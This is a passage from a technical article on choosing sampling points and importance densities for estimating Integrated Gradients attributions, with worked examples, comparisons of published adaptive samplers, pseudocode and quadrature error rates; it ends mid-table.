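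This has the same form as before, with the length $\|h\|$ in place of $|h_i|$, so the same inequality applies. The shared optimum and the total variance it leaves are

$$q^*(\alpha) = \frac{\|h(\alpha)\|}{\int_0^1 \|h\|\,d\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\left[\left(\int_0^1 \|h\|\,d\alpha\right)^2 - \|\mathrm{IG}\|^2\right].$$

In *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015), Alain, Lamb and colleagues proved this result for training neural networks. They sampled training examples instead of path positions, with probability proportional to the length of each example's gradient.

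The relevant length is that of $h$, which includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, not that of the raw gradient. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image has zero attribution however large its gradient is, so it shouldn't influence where the user samples.

### A two-feature example

Take $F(x_1, x_2) = \min\bigl(9x_1 + x_2,\; 1 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)\bigr)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Along the path the output is $\min(10\alpha, 1)$, which climbs to 1 over the first tenth and then stays flat. The path gradient is

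$$h(\alpha) = \begin{cases} (9,\ 1) & \text{for } \alpha < 0.1,\\ (0.5,\ -0.5) & \text{for } \alpha > 0.1, \end{cases}$$

so $\mathrm{IG} = (0.9 + 0.45,\ 0.1 - 0.45) = (1.35, -0.35)$, which adds up to the output change of 1. A third of feature 1's attribution comes from the plateau, and so does the negative sign of feature 2's.

Because $h$ is constant on each stretch, all that matters about a density is the share $p$ of draws it puts in the first tenth, provided it spreads them evenly within each stretch. The variances per draw are

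$$\frac{0.81}{p} + \frac{0.2025}{1-p} - 1.8225 \quad\text{for feature 1}, \qquad \frac{0.01}{p} + \frac{0.2025}{1-p} - 0.1225 \quad\text{for feature 2}.$$

| Density | Share in first tenth | Variance, feature 1 | Variance, feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 6.5025 | 0.2025 | 6.7050 |
| Best for feature 1 | 67% | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| Best for feature 2 | 18% | 2.8800 | 0.1800 | 3.0600 |
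| Shared optimum | 59% | 0.0474 | 0.3852 | 0.4326 |

The shared optimum cuts the total variance from 6.705 to 0.433, about 15 times less. With 50 gradients, the typical error of the attribution vector falls from 26% of its length to 7%. (The comparison is with random uniform draws. Ten evenly spaced midpoints would happen to be exact on this path.)

The best density differs between the two features, however. The one that is best for feature 1 removes all of its variance but raises feature 2's from 0.2025 to 0.5, because it takes draws away from the plateau, where most of feature 2's attribution comes from. Even the shared optimum leaves feature 2 with almost twice the variance it had under uniform sampling. It has the lowest total variance only because feature 1 started with much more, so the reduction there outweighs the increase for feature 2. A sampler that minimizes total variance can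 therefore estimate the sign or size of a small attribution less reliably than uniform sampling does.

Owen's lectures describe a way to reduce this conflict. The user samples from a mixture of densities, each tuned to one integrand, and corrects the estimate with control variates, which are functions with known integrals. The densities themselves can serve as control variates, since each integrates to 1. With the best coefficients, the variance of each integral's estimate is at most what it would be if the user kept only the draws from the best component for that integral. An equal mixture of the two single-feature densities therefore guarantees zero variance for feature 1 and at most $0.18/0.5 = 0.36$ per draw for feature 2. Using a separate component for each of 150,000 pixels isn't practical, but the method could work for a few groups of features.

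### Why some variance remains

The running integral of the path gradient $h$, starting at the baseline, traces a curve in the space of attributions from zero to $\mathrm{IG}$. The curve's length is $\int \|h\|$, and the straight-line distance between its ends is $\|\mathrm{IG}\|$. The minimum total variance is the squared length minus the squared distance, so it is zero only if the curve is straight, which means that $h$ points in the same direction all along the path.

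In the example, the curve runs from $(0,0)$ to $(0.9, 0.1)$, turns, and ends at $(1.35, -0.35)$. Its length is 1.542 and the distance between its ends is 1.395, which gives $1.542^2 - 1.395^2 \approx 0.433$.

Sampling from $q^*$ picks points uniformly along the length of this curve. Each weighted draw $h/q^*$ is then a vector of length 1.542 that points along the curve, so the draws differ only in direction. A density over positions can correct for the path gradient's length but not its direction. With one feature, the direction can change only by switching sign.

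### Weighting the features that matter

The sum of variances counts an error of 0.1 equally on every feature. This is a reasonable default for IG because every $h_i$ is in units of the model's output. Measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its change by 100 and divides its partial derivative by 100, so $h_i$ stays the same. In many other problems, the components have different units and equal weighting would be arbitrary.

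It is still determined mostly by features with large path gradients. *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (Beh and Morio, 2026) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter, using a seven-cell histogram of a normal distribution whose rarest cell has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The density with the lowest total squared error was 80,000 times worse than optimal when each error was measured relative to its cell's probability.

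To give feature $i$ a weight $v_i$, a user can minimise $\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i)$ instead. Replacing $h_i$ by $\sqrt{v_i}\,h_i$ in the derivation gives

$$q(\alpha) \propto \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i\,h_i(\alpha)^2}.$$

Setting $v_i = 1/\mathrm{IG}_i^2$ targets relative errors. In the example, this puts 35% of the draws in the first tenth. With 50 gradients, feature 2's typical error falls from 25% of its attribution under the shared optimum to 19%, while feature 1's rises from 2% to 9%. Uniform sampling gives 18% for feature 2 and 27% for feature 1, so switching from uniform sampling to the relative weighting raises feature 2's error by only one percentage point and cuts feature 1's by two thirds.

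Relative weights are risky on an image. Thousands of pixels have attributions close to zero, so their weights would be enormous and the density would be fitted mainly to these unimportant pixels. Adding a constant to $\mathrm{IG}_i^2$ in the denominator limits the weights. The weights also depend on the unknown attributions, so the user needs a rough estimate of them first.

A user can also give zero weight to features outside a region of interest, such as the part of a scan that contains a lesion. The density may then be zero at positions where those features have non-zero path gradients, which biases their attribution estimates. Mixing in some of the uniform density prevents this.

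Beh and Morio's theorem also covers combinations of features. If a user adds up the three colour channels of each pixel, or the embedding coordinates of each word, errors that cancel within a pixel or word don't matter. The best density is then proportional to the Euclidean norm of the vector of sums, which has one entry per pixel or word.

Minimising the variance of the summed attributions, to get the smallest completeness gap, can make the individual attributions wrong. The best density for the sum is proportional to $\left|\sum_i h_i\right|$, the rate at which the output changes. In the example, this sum is 10 in the first tenth of the path and 0 afterwards, so every draw lands in the first tenth and returns $(0.9, 0.1)$. The completeness gap is zero, but the attributions should be $(1.35, -0.35)$, because the individual features also contribute on the rest of the path, where the density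 is zero.

### When there is little to gain

Subtracting the optimal total variance from the uniform one shows how much importance sampling can save. The $\|\mathrm{IG}\|^2$ terms cancel, and the saving per draw is

$$\int_0^1 \|h\|^2\,d\alpha - \left(\int_0^1 \|h\|\,d\alpha\right)^2,$$

which is the variance of the length $\|h\|$ along the path. If the length is constant, uniform sampling is already optimal, however much $h$ turns.

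To get the ratio, let $c$ be the standard deviation of $\|h\|$ along the path divided by its mean, and let $R = \|\mathrm{IG}\|/\int\|h\|$, which is 1 for a straight curve and close to 0 for one that ends near where it began. Then

$$\frac{\text{uniform variance}}{\text{optimal variance}} = 1 + \frac{c^2}{1 - R^2}.$$

In the example, $c^2 = 2.64$ and $R^2 = 0.82$, which gives the factor of 15.5. With the same variation in length but directions that almost cancel, the factor would be only 3.6. If $\|h\|$ varied by 30% around its mean, the factor would be 1.5 at the example's value of $R$ and 1.09 with $R$ near zero. The gradient evaluations needed to find the density could easily cancel out such a small gain.

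Image classifiers seem to fall in between. Miglani and colleagues plotted the length of the raw gradient along a path and found that it spikes where the class score rises steeply, which favours importance sampling. But for Inception-v3, the part of the path after their 90% cut was longer than the part before it, and its attribution vector was longer by about the same factor, so the two parts contributed about equally per unit of path. This suggests a density with one level before the cut and another after it might not gain much over uniform sampling. The evidence is indirect, because gradients that cancel within a part don't show up in these vectors, and averages over whole parts can hide a narrow spike.

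In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) faded a photograph in from black. The output hardly changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, but the gradient's norm stayed large over the rest of the path, so a good density for such an image would still place samples there. They also compared the gradients at $\alpha = 0.1$, $0.5$ and $0.9$ with those elsewhere on the path for a photograph of a house finch, and concluded that gradient directions tend to correlate. They used this to explain why noisy attributions fail to cancel out. Correlated directions also mean a larger $R$, which lowers the minimum variance importance sampling can reach.

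Importance sampling can help much less in practice than in theory, as a related problem with diffusion models shows. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, and some pipelines use a trained one to supply gradients for building a 3D object from a text description. The gradients are averages over a noise level between 0 and 1. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which the optimal density did as well as uniform sampling given three to four times the compute. In the real pipeline, a density that closely followed the average gradient length did only as well as uniform sampling given about 20% more compute. Part of the difference is that gradients at a given noise level are random, and no choice of noise level removes that randomness. On an IG path, $\alpha$ determines $h(\alpha)$, so this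 limit doesn't apply.

A user can estimate the possible gain for a given input from draws already made. Kutsuna (2025), in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, gives formulas that carry over directly to a path. For draws from any density that covers it, with weights $w_k = 1/q(\alpha_k)$,

$$\text{uniform: } \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m w_k\|h(\alpha_k)\|^2 - \|\mathrm{IG}\|^2, \qquad \text{optimal: } \left(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m w_k\|h(\alpha_k)\|\right)^2 - \|\mathrm{IG}\|^2 .$$

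The user has to use an estimate of IG, so the results are rough when $m$ is small. If no draw has hit a spike, that spike is missing from both the estimate and the results.

Kutsuna expresses the gain as the number of uniform draws that would give the same variance. By that measure, 50 draws from the shared optimum in the example are equivalent to 775 uniform draws. The more familiar effective sample size, $\left(\sum w_k\right)^2/\sum w_k^2$, would be about 25 for the same 50 draws. It depends only on the weights and can never exceed $m$, so it can't show an improvement over uniform sampling.

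### The optimum is unknown, but a rough version will do

Nobody can write down $q^*$ before computing gradients, because finding $\|h\|$ at one position requires one gradient. A user who had computed enough gradients to know the whole curve could integrate $h$ directly.

Fortunately, the total variance isn't very sensitive to small errors in $q$. Substituting $\|h\| = q^*\int\|h\|$ into the variance formula shows that any other density adds

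$$\frac1m\left(\int_0^1\|h\|\,d\alpha\right)^2 \int_0^1 \frac{(q - q^*)^2}{q}\,d\alpha$$

to the minimum. The error enters as a square. If the ratio $q^*/q$ stays within 20% of 1 everywhere, the extra variance per draw is at most 4% of $\left(\int\|h\|\right)^2$, or 0.095 in the example. Putting half the draws in the first tenth, instead of 59%, gives a total of 0.505, which is still 13 times better than uniform.

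Alain and colleagues saw something similar in training, where their gradient lengths were always slightly out of date because the network had changed since they computed them. In all their practical experiments, the total variance with these lengths was between the ideal value and the value under uniform sampling.

Because of the division by $q$, sampling a stretch too rarely raises the variance much more than sampling it too often. If the user in the example put 95% of the draws in the first tenth, the total variance would be 7.02, slightly higher than with uniform sampling, and at 99% it would be 39.

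## How can an importance function be built without spending the gradient budget?

The best density is proportional to $\|h\|$, the length of the path gradient, and a rough approximation works almost as well. Even an approximation requires some knowledge of how that length varies along the path, and each gradient a user computes only to learn this leaves one fewer for the estimate. Three kinds of information take less compute or can be reused: forward passes at points on the same path, a few pilot gradients that also count towards the estimate, and gradients from other inputs to the same model.

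### What the information costs

*The dark side of the forces* (2024), a paper on machine-learned models of the forces between atoms, estimates that one gradient takes as much compute as about two forward passes in a fully connected network and two to three in a transformer. A forward pass therefore takes between a third and a half of the compute of a gradient.

| Source | Example | Cost in gradients | What the user learns |
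|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 9 points on the path | 3 to 4.5 per input | Net output change in each of 8 cells |
| Pilot gradients | 10 points on the path | 10 per input, reusable | $\lVert h\rVert$ at 10 positions |
| Other inputs | 200 images, 128 points each | 25,600, once per model | A typical profile along the path |

Two of the nine forward passes are at the baseline and the input, where the completeness check needs them anyway.

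The figures for other inputs come from *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024), which used such a profile to place the points of a fixed rule. Building the profile took 0.64 gradients per image when averaged over the roughly 40,000 images then explained. With only 20 images to explain, it would take 1,280 gradients per image.

To build one density for many inputs from stored gradients, the user can treat the features of all the images as one long list. The derivation of the shared optimum then gives a density proportional to the square root of the average of $\|h\|^2$ over the images. This density will fit some images badly, and it is specific to one model. Miglani and colleagues found that the class score completed 90% of its change by an average $\alpha$ of 0.28 for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19.

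A gradient count can easily omit the computation used to find an allocation. Achara and colleagues gave more points to five of their 128 reference prompts and report a total of 73,216 gradients. They say this total excludes earlier calculations, repeated evaluations and diagnostic checks, so it doesn't measure the real saving.

### Placing steps by the change in class probability

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, rely on forward passes. They noticed that a classifier makes up its mind over a short part of the path. For one of their images, the class probability was already 0.83 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and finished at 0.89. Their method has four steps:

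1. Cut the path into equal intervals and run the network forward at every boundary.
2. Compute the absolute change in class probability across each interval, as a share of the total.
3. Divide the $m$ gradients among the intervals in proportion to the square root of that change.
4. Run ordinary, evenly spaced IG inside each interval and add up the results.

They tried dividing the gradients in proportion to the change, but this left almost none for the flat intervals. For their image, suppose the probability starts near zero and the final 0.06 of the rise is spread evenly over the last three quarters of the path. With 50 gradients, proportional division gives the first quarter 47 and each of the others one. Dividing in proportion to the square root of the change gives the first quarter about 34 and the others about five each.

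In tests on ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, the method needed 2.7 times fewer steps than evenly spaced IG to bring the completeness gap below 0.02, and it ran 2.6 times faster. With a threshold of 0.005, both factors were 3.6. The extra forward passes took between 0.2% and 3.2% of the total running time.

That overhead is small partly because the total step counts were large. Bhat and Raychowdhury put the usual number of steps at 200 to 1,000, and nine forward passes take about 2% as much compute as 200 gradients. The same nine passes would use 15% to 23% of a 20-gradient budget.

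The gap shrank as the number of intervals increased to eight, then grew again, which they attributed to some intervals receiving hardly any steps. Their formula may also contribute, because as printed it adds up $m + 1$ gradients but divides by $m$. This overstates a constant path gradient by 20% in an interval with five steps. Using the midpoints of the steps avoids this error.

### The adaptive sampler in Integrated Decision Gradients

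*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea with a much finer grid. It runs the network forward at $N$ evenly spaced positions and gives each cell between them a share of the $M$ gradients proportional to the growth of the class score there, rounded to a whole number. It spaces the gradients evenly within each cell and weights each one by the cell's width divided by the number of gradients in the cell. The paper sets both $N$ and $M$ to 50. In its illustration, 31 of the 50 gradients fall in the first fifth of the path, where the score climbs from 0 to 7.2.

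They designed the sampler for their own attribution method, which multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output and so estimates a different integral from ordinary IG. They also tried it on ordinary IG with ResNet-101, using insertion and deletion tests to measure how well the attributions rank the pixels. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image, highest attribution first, and the deletion test removes pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the class probability rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion.

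| Method | Insertion, even spacing | Insertion, adaptive | Deletion, even spacing | Deletion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.513 | 0.532 | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.546 | 0.586 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. Walker and colleagues call the effect on IG minor. That is fair for insertion, where IG improved about half as much as their own method, but on deletion IG improved by 0.021, nearly as much as their method's 0.025.

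The sampler's 50 forward passes take as much compute as 17 to 25 gradients, so a comparison at equal compute would give evenly spaced IG between 67 and 75 steps. A coarser grid might be enough. When they varied $N$ on ten images, their method's deletion score improved sharply between $N = 5$ and $N = 20$, though they chose $N = M$ because the scores were most stable there.

### Why one paper found a large gain and the other a small one

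The papers disagree mostly because they measured different things. Bhat and Raychowdhury measured the completeness gap, which is the error in integrating the sum of the entries of $h$. Their method concentrates gradient evaluations where that sum is large, so it is well suited to reducing the gap. The ranking tests of Walker and colleagues don't measure integration error, and an estimate can get much closer to the true integral without changing which pixels rank highest.

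A ranking score can also improve because the estimate got worse. With 50 gradients, a cell gets none if it has less than 1% of the growth, because its share rounds to zero, or if the model's score falls there, because its share is negative. The sampler then drops that part of the integral. Split IG, which deliberately drops the flat part of the path, also ranked pixels better than full IG, so some of the gain for IG may come from truncating the integral.

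The two papers also use different outputs. Bhat and Raychowdhury explain the class probability $p$, whose gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.10 at $p = 0.89$, so it damps the gradients on the plateau in their example image. Walker and colleagues plot the raw score, which has no such factor, so more of the integral can come from the plateau. Miglani and colleagues caution that the damping depends on where the probability settles. If it settles near 0.5, the factor is largest on the plateau.

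Neither paper compared individual pixel attributions from its adaptively spaced IG with a reference computed from many more steps. The 2.6- to 3.6-fold speed-up is therefore good evidence about the completeness gap, but only weak evidence about individual attributions.

### Turning an allocation into a density

Both methods are fixed rules: the same image always gives the same positions. To get an importance function, the user keeps the shares and draws the positions at random. With $K$ equal cells and a share $p_j$ for cell $j$, the density is

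$$q(\alpha) = K\,p_j \quad\text{for } \alpha \text{ in cell } j .$$

To draw a position, the user picks a cell with probability $p_j$ and then a uniform position inside it. In the four-interval example, the first quarter has a share of 68%, so its density is 2.73 and its importance weight is 0.37. In each of the other quarters, the density is 0.42 and the weight is 2.36.

Random sampling doesn't require rounding each cell's allocation to a whole number. With a budget of 50, a cell with a 0.4% share gets 0.2 draws on average. Most runs miss it, but when a draw lands there, its weight makes up for the runs that missed. A fixed rule that rounds the cell's allocation down to zero leaves it out every time. A share of exactly zero is just as harmful with random sampling, because the cell is never drawn.

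If the user could measure $h$, the best shares for a density of this form would be proportional to the square root of $\int \|h\|^2\,d\alpha$ over each cell. Taking the square root of the output change is a hedge and doesn't follow from this formula. It makes the shares more equal in case the output predicts $\|h\|$ poorly.

### A flat output can hide large gradients

It often is a poor guide. The output changes at the rate $\sum_i h_i$, and all that links this sum to the length of $h$ is the inequality

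$$\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\Bigr| \le \sqrt n\,\|h\| .$$

Where the output is steep, the path gradient must be nonzero. But the gradient can still be large where the output is flat, because large positive and negative entries may cancel. A cell can also show no net change because the output rose and fell back between its boundaries.

This happens in real networks. Kapishnikov and colleagues faded in a photograph from black and report that the gradient's norm was about ten times that of its component along the path. They conclude that features with no influence on the output's change can dominate the gradient at any one point.

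Their measurement covers one image, but Miglani and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,500. Inception-v3's class score completed 99% of its change about halfway along the path on average, but the rest of the path contributed an attribution vector 1.57 times as long as the one from the earlier part. The ratio was 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19. If the score rises steadily, a density proportional to output change gives the later part about 1% of the draws, so with 50 gradients there is a 60% chance that none lands there.

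In the two-feature example, which is the extreme case, a density built from output change alone puts no samples in the last nine tenths of the path, so the estimate converges to $(0.9, 0.1)$ instead of $(1.35, -0.35)$.

Taking the square root doesn't help here, since the square root of zero is zero. It would help if the plateau sloped very slightly. If the output rose by 0.91 in the first tenth and 0.01 in each of the others, the square root would put 51% of the draws in the first tenth, close to the ideal 59%, while proportional division would put 91% there. But whether a plateau slopes slightly or not at all has little to do with how large its gradients are, so the square root isn't a reliable fix.

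### Mixing in the uniform density

The remedy is a defensive mixture. The name comes from Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, who used one to estimate how much oil an electric utility should keep in stock. If $q_0$ is the density built from output change, the user samples from

$$q(\alpha) = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,q_0(\alpha),$$

where $\lambda$ is the uniform share. The density never falls below $\lambda$, so no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$, and the estimate converges to IG however wrong $q_0$ is.

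Take $\lambda = 0.2$ in the two-feature example. The first tenth gets all of the 80% from $q_0$ and a tenth of the uniform 20%, which makes 82%, and the plateau gets 18%. The density is 8.2 in the first tenth and 0.2 on the plateau, so the two possible draws are

$$\frac{(9,\,1)}{8.2} = (1.098,\ 0.122) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(0.5,\,-0.5)}{0.2} = (2.5,\ -2.5).$$

Their average, with probabilities 0.82 and 0.18, is $(1.35, -0.35)$, which is correct. The total variance per draw is

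$$\frac{0.82}{0.82} + \frac{0.405}{0.18} - 1.945 = 1.305,$$

about five times below the 6.705 of uniform sampling. All of that gain goes to feature 1, whose variance falls from 6.50 to 0.29. Feature 2's variance rises to 1.01, five times its value under uniform sampling, because the plateau still gets too few draws.

A larger uniform share does better:

| Uniform share $\lambda$ | Total variance | Variance, feature 2 | Total variance with fixed counts |
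|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.456 | 2.138 | 0.380 |
| 20% | 1.305 | 1.015 | 0.159 |
| 50% | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.081 |
| 100% (uniform) | 6.705 | 0.203 | 6.705 |

At 50%, the total is within about 3% of the best that independent draws from any density can reach on this path.

Hesterberg generally used shares between 10% and 50%, and recommends the upper end when $q_0$ may not resemble the ideal density or when one sample has to serve many outputs. Both conditions hold for an image, because $q_0$ comes from the output alone and one set of gradients serves every pixel, so 50% is a more sensible default than 10%. In one example, Hesterberg uses a single density to estimate both a tail probability and the mean of a normal distribution. Moving the draws into the upper tail cut the variance of the estimated tail probability by a factor of 37 but multiplied the variance of the estimated mean by 1,433.

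Owen gives a limit on the damage that a bad $q_0$ can do to any one feature:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i\bigr) \le \frac{\sigma_{i,\text{uniform}}^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{IG}_i^2}{\lambda m},$$

where $\sigma_{i,\text{uniform}}^2$ is the variance per uniform draw. He also warns that the mixture can lose to a very good $q_0$ used alone. The loss has a limit too. Since $q$ is at least $(1-\lambda)q_0$, the mean square of a draw can grow by at most a factor of $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 1.25 for a 20% share. In the example, mixing 20% uniform into the optimal density raises the total variance from 0.433 to 0.523. That is cheap insurance for anyone who doesn't already know the optimum.

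The last column of the table shows a further improvement that needs no extra gradients. The user takes exactly $\lambda m$ draws from the uniform density and the rest from $q_0$, rather than choosing the density at random for each draw. In the example, this removes most of the remaining variance because every draw from $q_0$ returns the same vector. With a 20% uniform share, even feature 2's variance drops to 0.124, below its value under uniform sampling. The gain will be smaller on real paths, where gradients vary within each stretch. In Hesterberg's oil problem, fixing the counts made the plain weighted estimate 4 times as efficient for the cost of holding stock and 1.3 times as efficient for the cost of shortages.

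Every draw must still get the weight $1/q$, where $q$ is the density of the whole mixture, whichever part produced the draw. Dividing each gradient by the density of its own part is correct only when every part covers the path. In the example with a 20% share, dividing this way would make the estimate converge to $0.2 \times (1.35, -0.35) + 0.8 \times (0.9, 0.1) = (0.99, 0.01)$.

### When to spend a few gradients

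Pilot gradients measure the right quantity, $\|h\|$, so they can show that a plateau matters. But each one covers only a single position, and ten independent uniform draws miss the first tenth of the example path 35% of the time. Taking one draw from each tenth avoids this, and because $h$ is constant within each tenth of the example path, the ten values of $\|h\|$ give the optimal shares exactly.

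Pilot gradients are more likely to miss a narrower rise. If the output rose only within 1% of the path, one draw per tenth would have only a 10% chance of landing there. Forward passes at the cell boundaries would always detect the rise, since the difference between two outputs includes all the change between them. Pilot gradients are still useful for finding long stretches where the output is flat but the gradients are large, so a user who has the budget for both methods can mix the two resulting densities with the uniform one.

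The pilot gradients can also contribute to the final estimate. If there is one draw in each of ten equal cells, their simple average is an unbiased estimate of IG. With 10 pilot gradients and 40 from the final density, the user can combine the two estimates with weights of 20% and 80%, fixed before looking at the results.

At very small budgets the pilot uses too much of the budget, so it is better to base the importance function on output changes and mix in a large uniform share. The procedure below uses the square-root allocation of Bhat and Raychowdhury with fixed counts. It resets the uniform share $\lambda$ after rounding so that the weights match the draws. With $\lambda = 0.5$, no weight exceeds about 2. That value and eight cells are reasonable starting points, though nobody has yet tuned them for this estimator. The budget $m$ is what remains after the forward passes.

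```
input: model F, input x, baseline x0, gradients m, cells K, uniform share lam

for j = 0 to K:
    s[j] = F(x0 + (j/K) * (x - x0))          # forward passes only
for j = 1 to K:
    d[j] = sqrt(abs(s[j] - s[j-1]))
if sum(d) == 0:
    p[j] = 1/K for every j                   # no information: sample uniformly
else:
    p[j] = d[j] / sum(d) for every j

m_u = max(1, round(lam * m))                 # number of uniform draws
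lam = m_u / m                                # match the share to the count
positions = m_u uniform draws from [0, 1]
repeat m - m_u times:
    pick cell j with probability p[j]
    add a uniform draw from cell j to positions

IG = 0
for a in positions:
    j = the cell that contains a
    q = lam + (1 - lam) * K * p[j]           # density of the whole mixture
    h = (x - x0) * gradient of F at x0 + a * (x - x0)
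    IG = IG + h / (q * m)
return IG
```

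## Do random points beat fixed points for the same number of gradients?

Most people compute IG with fixed points. The usage example in *Integrated Gradients*, a documentation page for the Alibi explanation library, uses 50 Gauss–Legendre quadrature points, and the experiments in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) used 100 points. Independent random points usually do worse than fixed ones on a path, because they cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. Spreading the random points out removes most of this disadvantage. If they are also drawn from a good density, they can beat evenly spaced points.

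### Error rates on one path

The left sum, the midpoint rule and stratified sampling all divide the path into $m$ equal cells, take one gradient in each, and average the gradients with equal weights. The left sum takes the gradient at the left end of each cell, the midpoint rule takes it at the centre, and stratified sampling takes it at a random position inside the cell. The trapezoid rule uses the same cells but averages the gradients at both ends of each, so it needs $m+1$ gradients. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points and weights from a table. With $m$ points it integrates every polynomial up to degree $2m-1$ exactly, as *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) explains.

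Suppose first that $h$ is smooth. It changes by about $h'/m$ across a cell, and the left sum ignores this change, so its errors add up to about $(h(1)-h(0))/(2m)$. With the midpoint rule, the errors from the two halves of a cell nearly cancel, leaving a total of only about $(h'(1)-h'(0))/(24m^2)$. Both rules take the same number of gradients, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out, so there is little reason to use the left sum. In stratified sampling, each cell contributes an independent random error of order $1/m^2$. These errors partly cancel, so the total is of order $\sqrt m/m^2 = m^{-3/2}$.

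The last column of this table gives the error for $h(\alpha) = 3\alpha^2$, which comes from $F(x) = x^3$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The true integral is 1. For random points, the error is the root-mean-square error over many runs.

| Rule | Smooth $h$ | $h$ with jumps | $h = 3\alpha^2$, 8 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random points | $m^{-1/2}$ | $m^{-1/2}$ | 0.32 |
| Left sum | $m^{-1}$ | $m^{-1}$ | 0.18 |
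| Stratified random points | $m^{-3/2}$ | $m^{-1}$ | 0.044 |
| Trapezoid | $m^{-2}$ | $m^{-1}$ | 0.010 |
| Midpoint | $m^{-2}$ | $m^{-1}$ | 0.004 |
| Gauss–Legendre | faster than any power of $m$ | $m^{-1}$ | 0 |

Importance sampling with independent draws stays in the first row. A better density lowers the variance but doesn't change the rate.

Jumps remove most of the differences between rules. If $h$ jumps once, most of an evenly spaced rule's error comes from the cell containing the jump, which covers $1/m$ of the path. *Monte Carlo Integration*, a textbook-style chapter on methods for computer graphics, states that no fixed one-dimensional rule converges faster than $1/m$ when the position of the jump isn't known in advance. Gauss–Legendre also loses its lead on milder irregularities. For integrands that are continuous but have a kink, *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis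 quadrature* (Xiang and Bornemann, 2012) conjectures from numerical experiments that Gauss–Legendre's error falls like $m^{-2}$, no faster than the midpoint rule's, but proves only $m^{-3/2}$.

The constants still differ. Ramamoorthi, Anderson and colleagues (2012), in *A Theory of Monte Carlo Visibility Sampling*, worked them out for soft shadows, where a strip of light is either visible or blocked at each position. Averaged over all places where a jump of size $J$ might fall, the root-mean-square error is

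$$\frac{J}{\sqrt3\,m}\ \text{(cell ends)}, \qquad \frac{J}{\sqrt6\,m}\ \text{(random within cells)}, \qquad \frac{J}{\sqrt{12}\,m}\ \text{(cell centres)}.$$

Stratified sampling therefore needs about 41% more points than the midpoint rule for the same accuracy. With two jumps in different cells, shifting the whole grid of points by one shared random amount does as well as the midpoint rule. This is unbiased, because each point is still uniformly distributed within its cell. But on a smooth $h$, its error falls only like $1/m$, because the shift moves every point the same way.

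Random points have one theoretical advantage, which applies when all we know about $h$ is a limit on its slope. The best guaranteed error for a fixed rule is then of order $1/m$, while randomised methods can guarantee a typical error of order $m^{-3/2}$. *Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration* (Leluc, Zhuman and colleagues, 2023) reports that stratification reaches that rate. The guarantee for fixed points is weaker because someone who knows their positions can construct an $h$ that is zero at all of them and large in between. A trained network has no reason to have such a gradient, so we can infer little from these guarantees about a typical image.

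Leluc and colleagues also show how to get the faster rate from independent draws by reweighting the points after drawing them, according to how isolated each one is. The weights depend only on the points' positions, so the same set would work for every feature.

### Why a ReLU network has a staircase gradient

The jumps matter because many image classifiers have path gradients made of nothing else. Take a network with one hidden layer and a raw class score, or logit,

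$$F(x) = w^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b), \qquad \nabla F(x) = A^\top D\,w .$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose input is positive and a 0 for every other unit. The point $x$ affects the gradient only through $D$, which changes only when some unit's input crosses zero, so the gradient is constant between crossings. The same argument holds for deeper networks, which have more matrices in the product, so $h$ is piecewise constant along the path.

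This applies to the logit. Softmax multiplies gradients by probabilities that vary with $\alpha$, so the steps of a class probability's gradient are sloped or curved. Networks with smooth activations have no jumps, but their gradients can still change sharply.

### ExactLine

If $h$ is a staircase, a user who knows where the steps are can integrate it exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds the steps. Their example is a loan model with two units. The applicant is 20, earns \$30,000, and expects to earn \$50,000 at 30. Along the line between these two inputs, the first unit's input rises from $-1$ to $2$, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The second unit's input falls from $4$ to $-2$, so that unit switches off after two thirds. These two switches divide the line into three pieces.

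For a deep network, ExactLine finds the crossings in the first layer and cuts the line there. Each piece is still straight when it enters the next layer, so ExactLine can repeat the calculation layer by layer. Multiplying one gradient from each final piece by that piece's width and adding up the results gives the exact IG, apart from floating-point rounding.

This gave Sotoudeh and Thakur a correct answer to compare with. They tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, with a black baseline. They first used the left sum with enough points for the attributions to roughly add up, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The mean relative error of the attributions was 25%, 24% and 45%. Then they counted how many points each rule needed to get within 5% of the exact attributions and stay there for up to five more points:

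| Network | Pieces on the path | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
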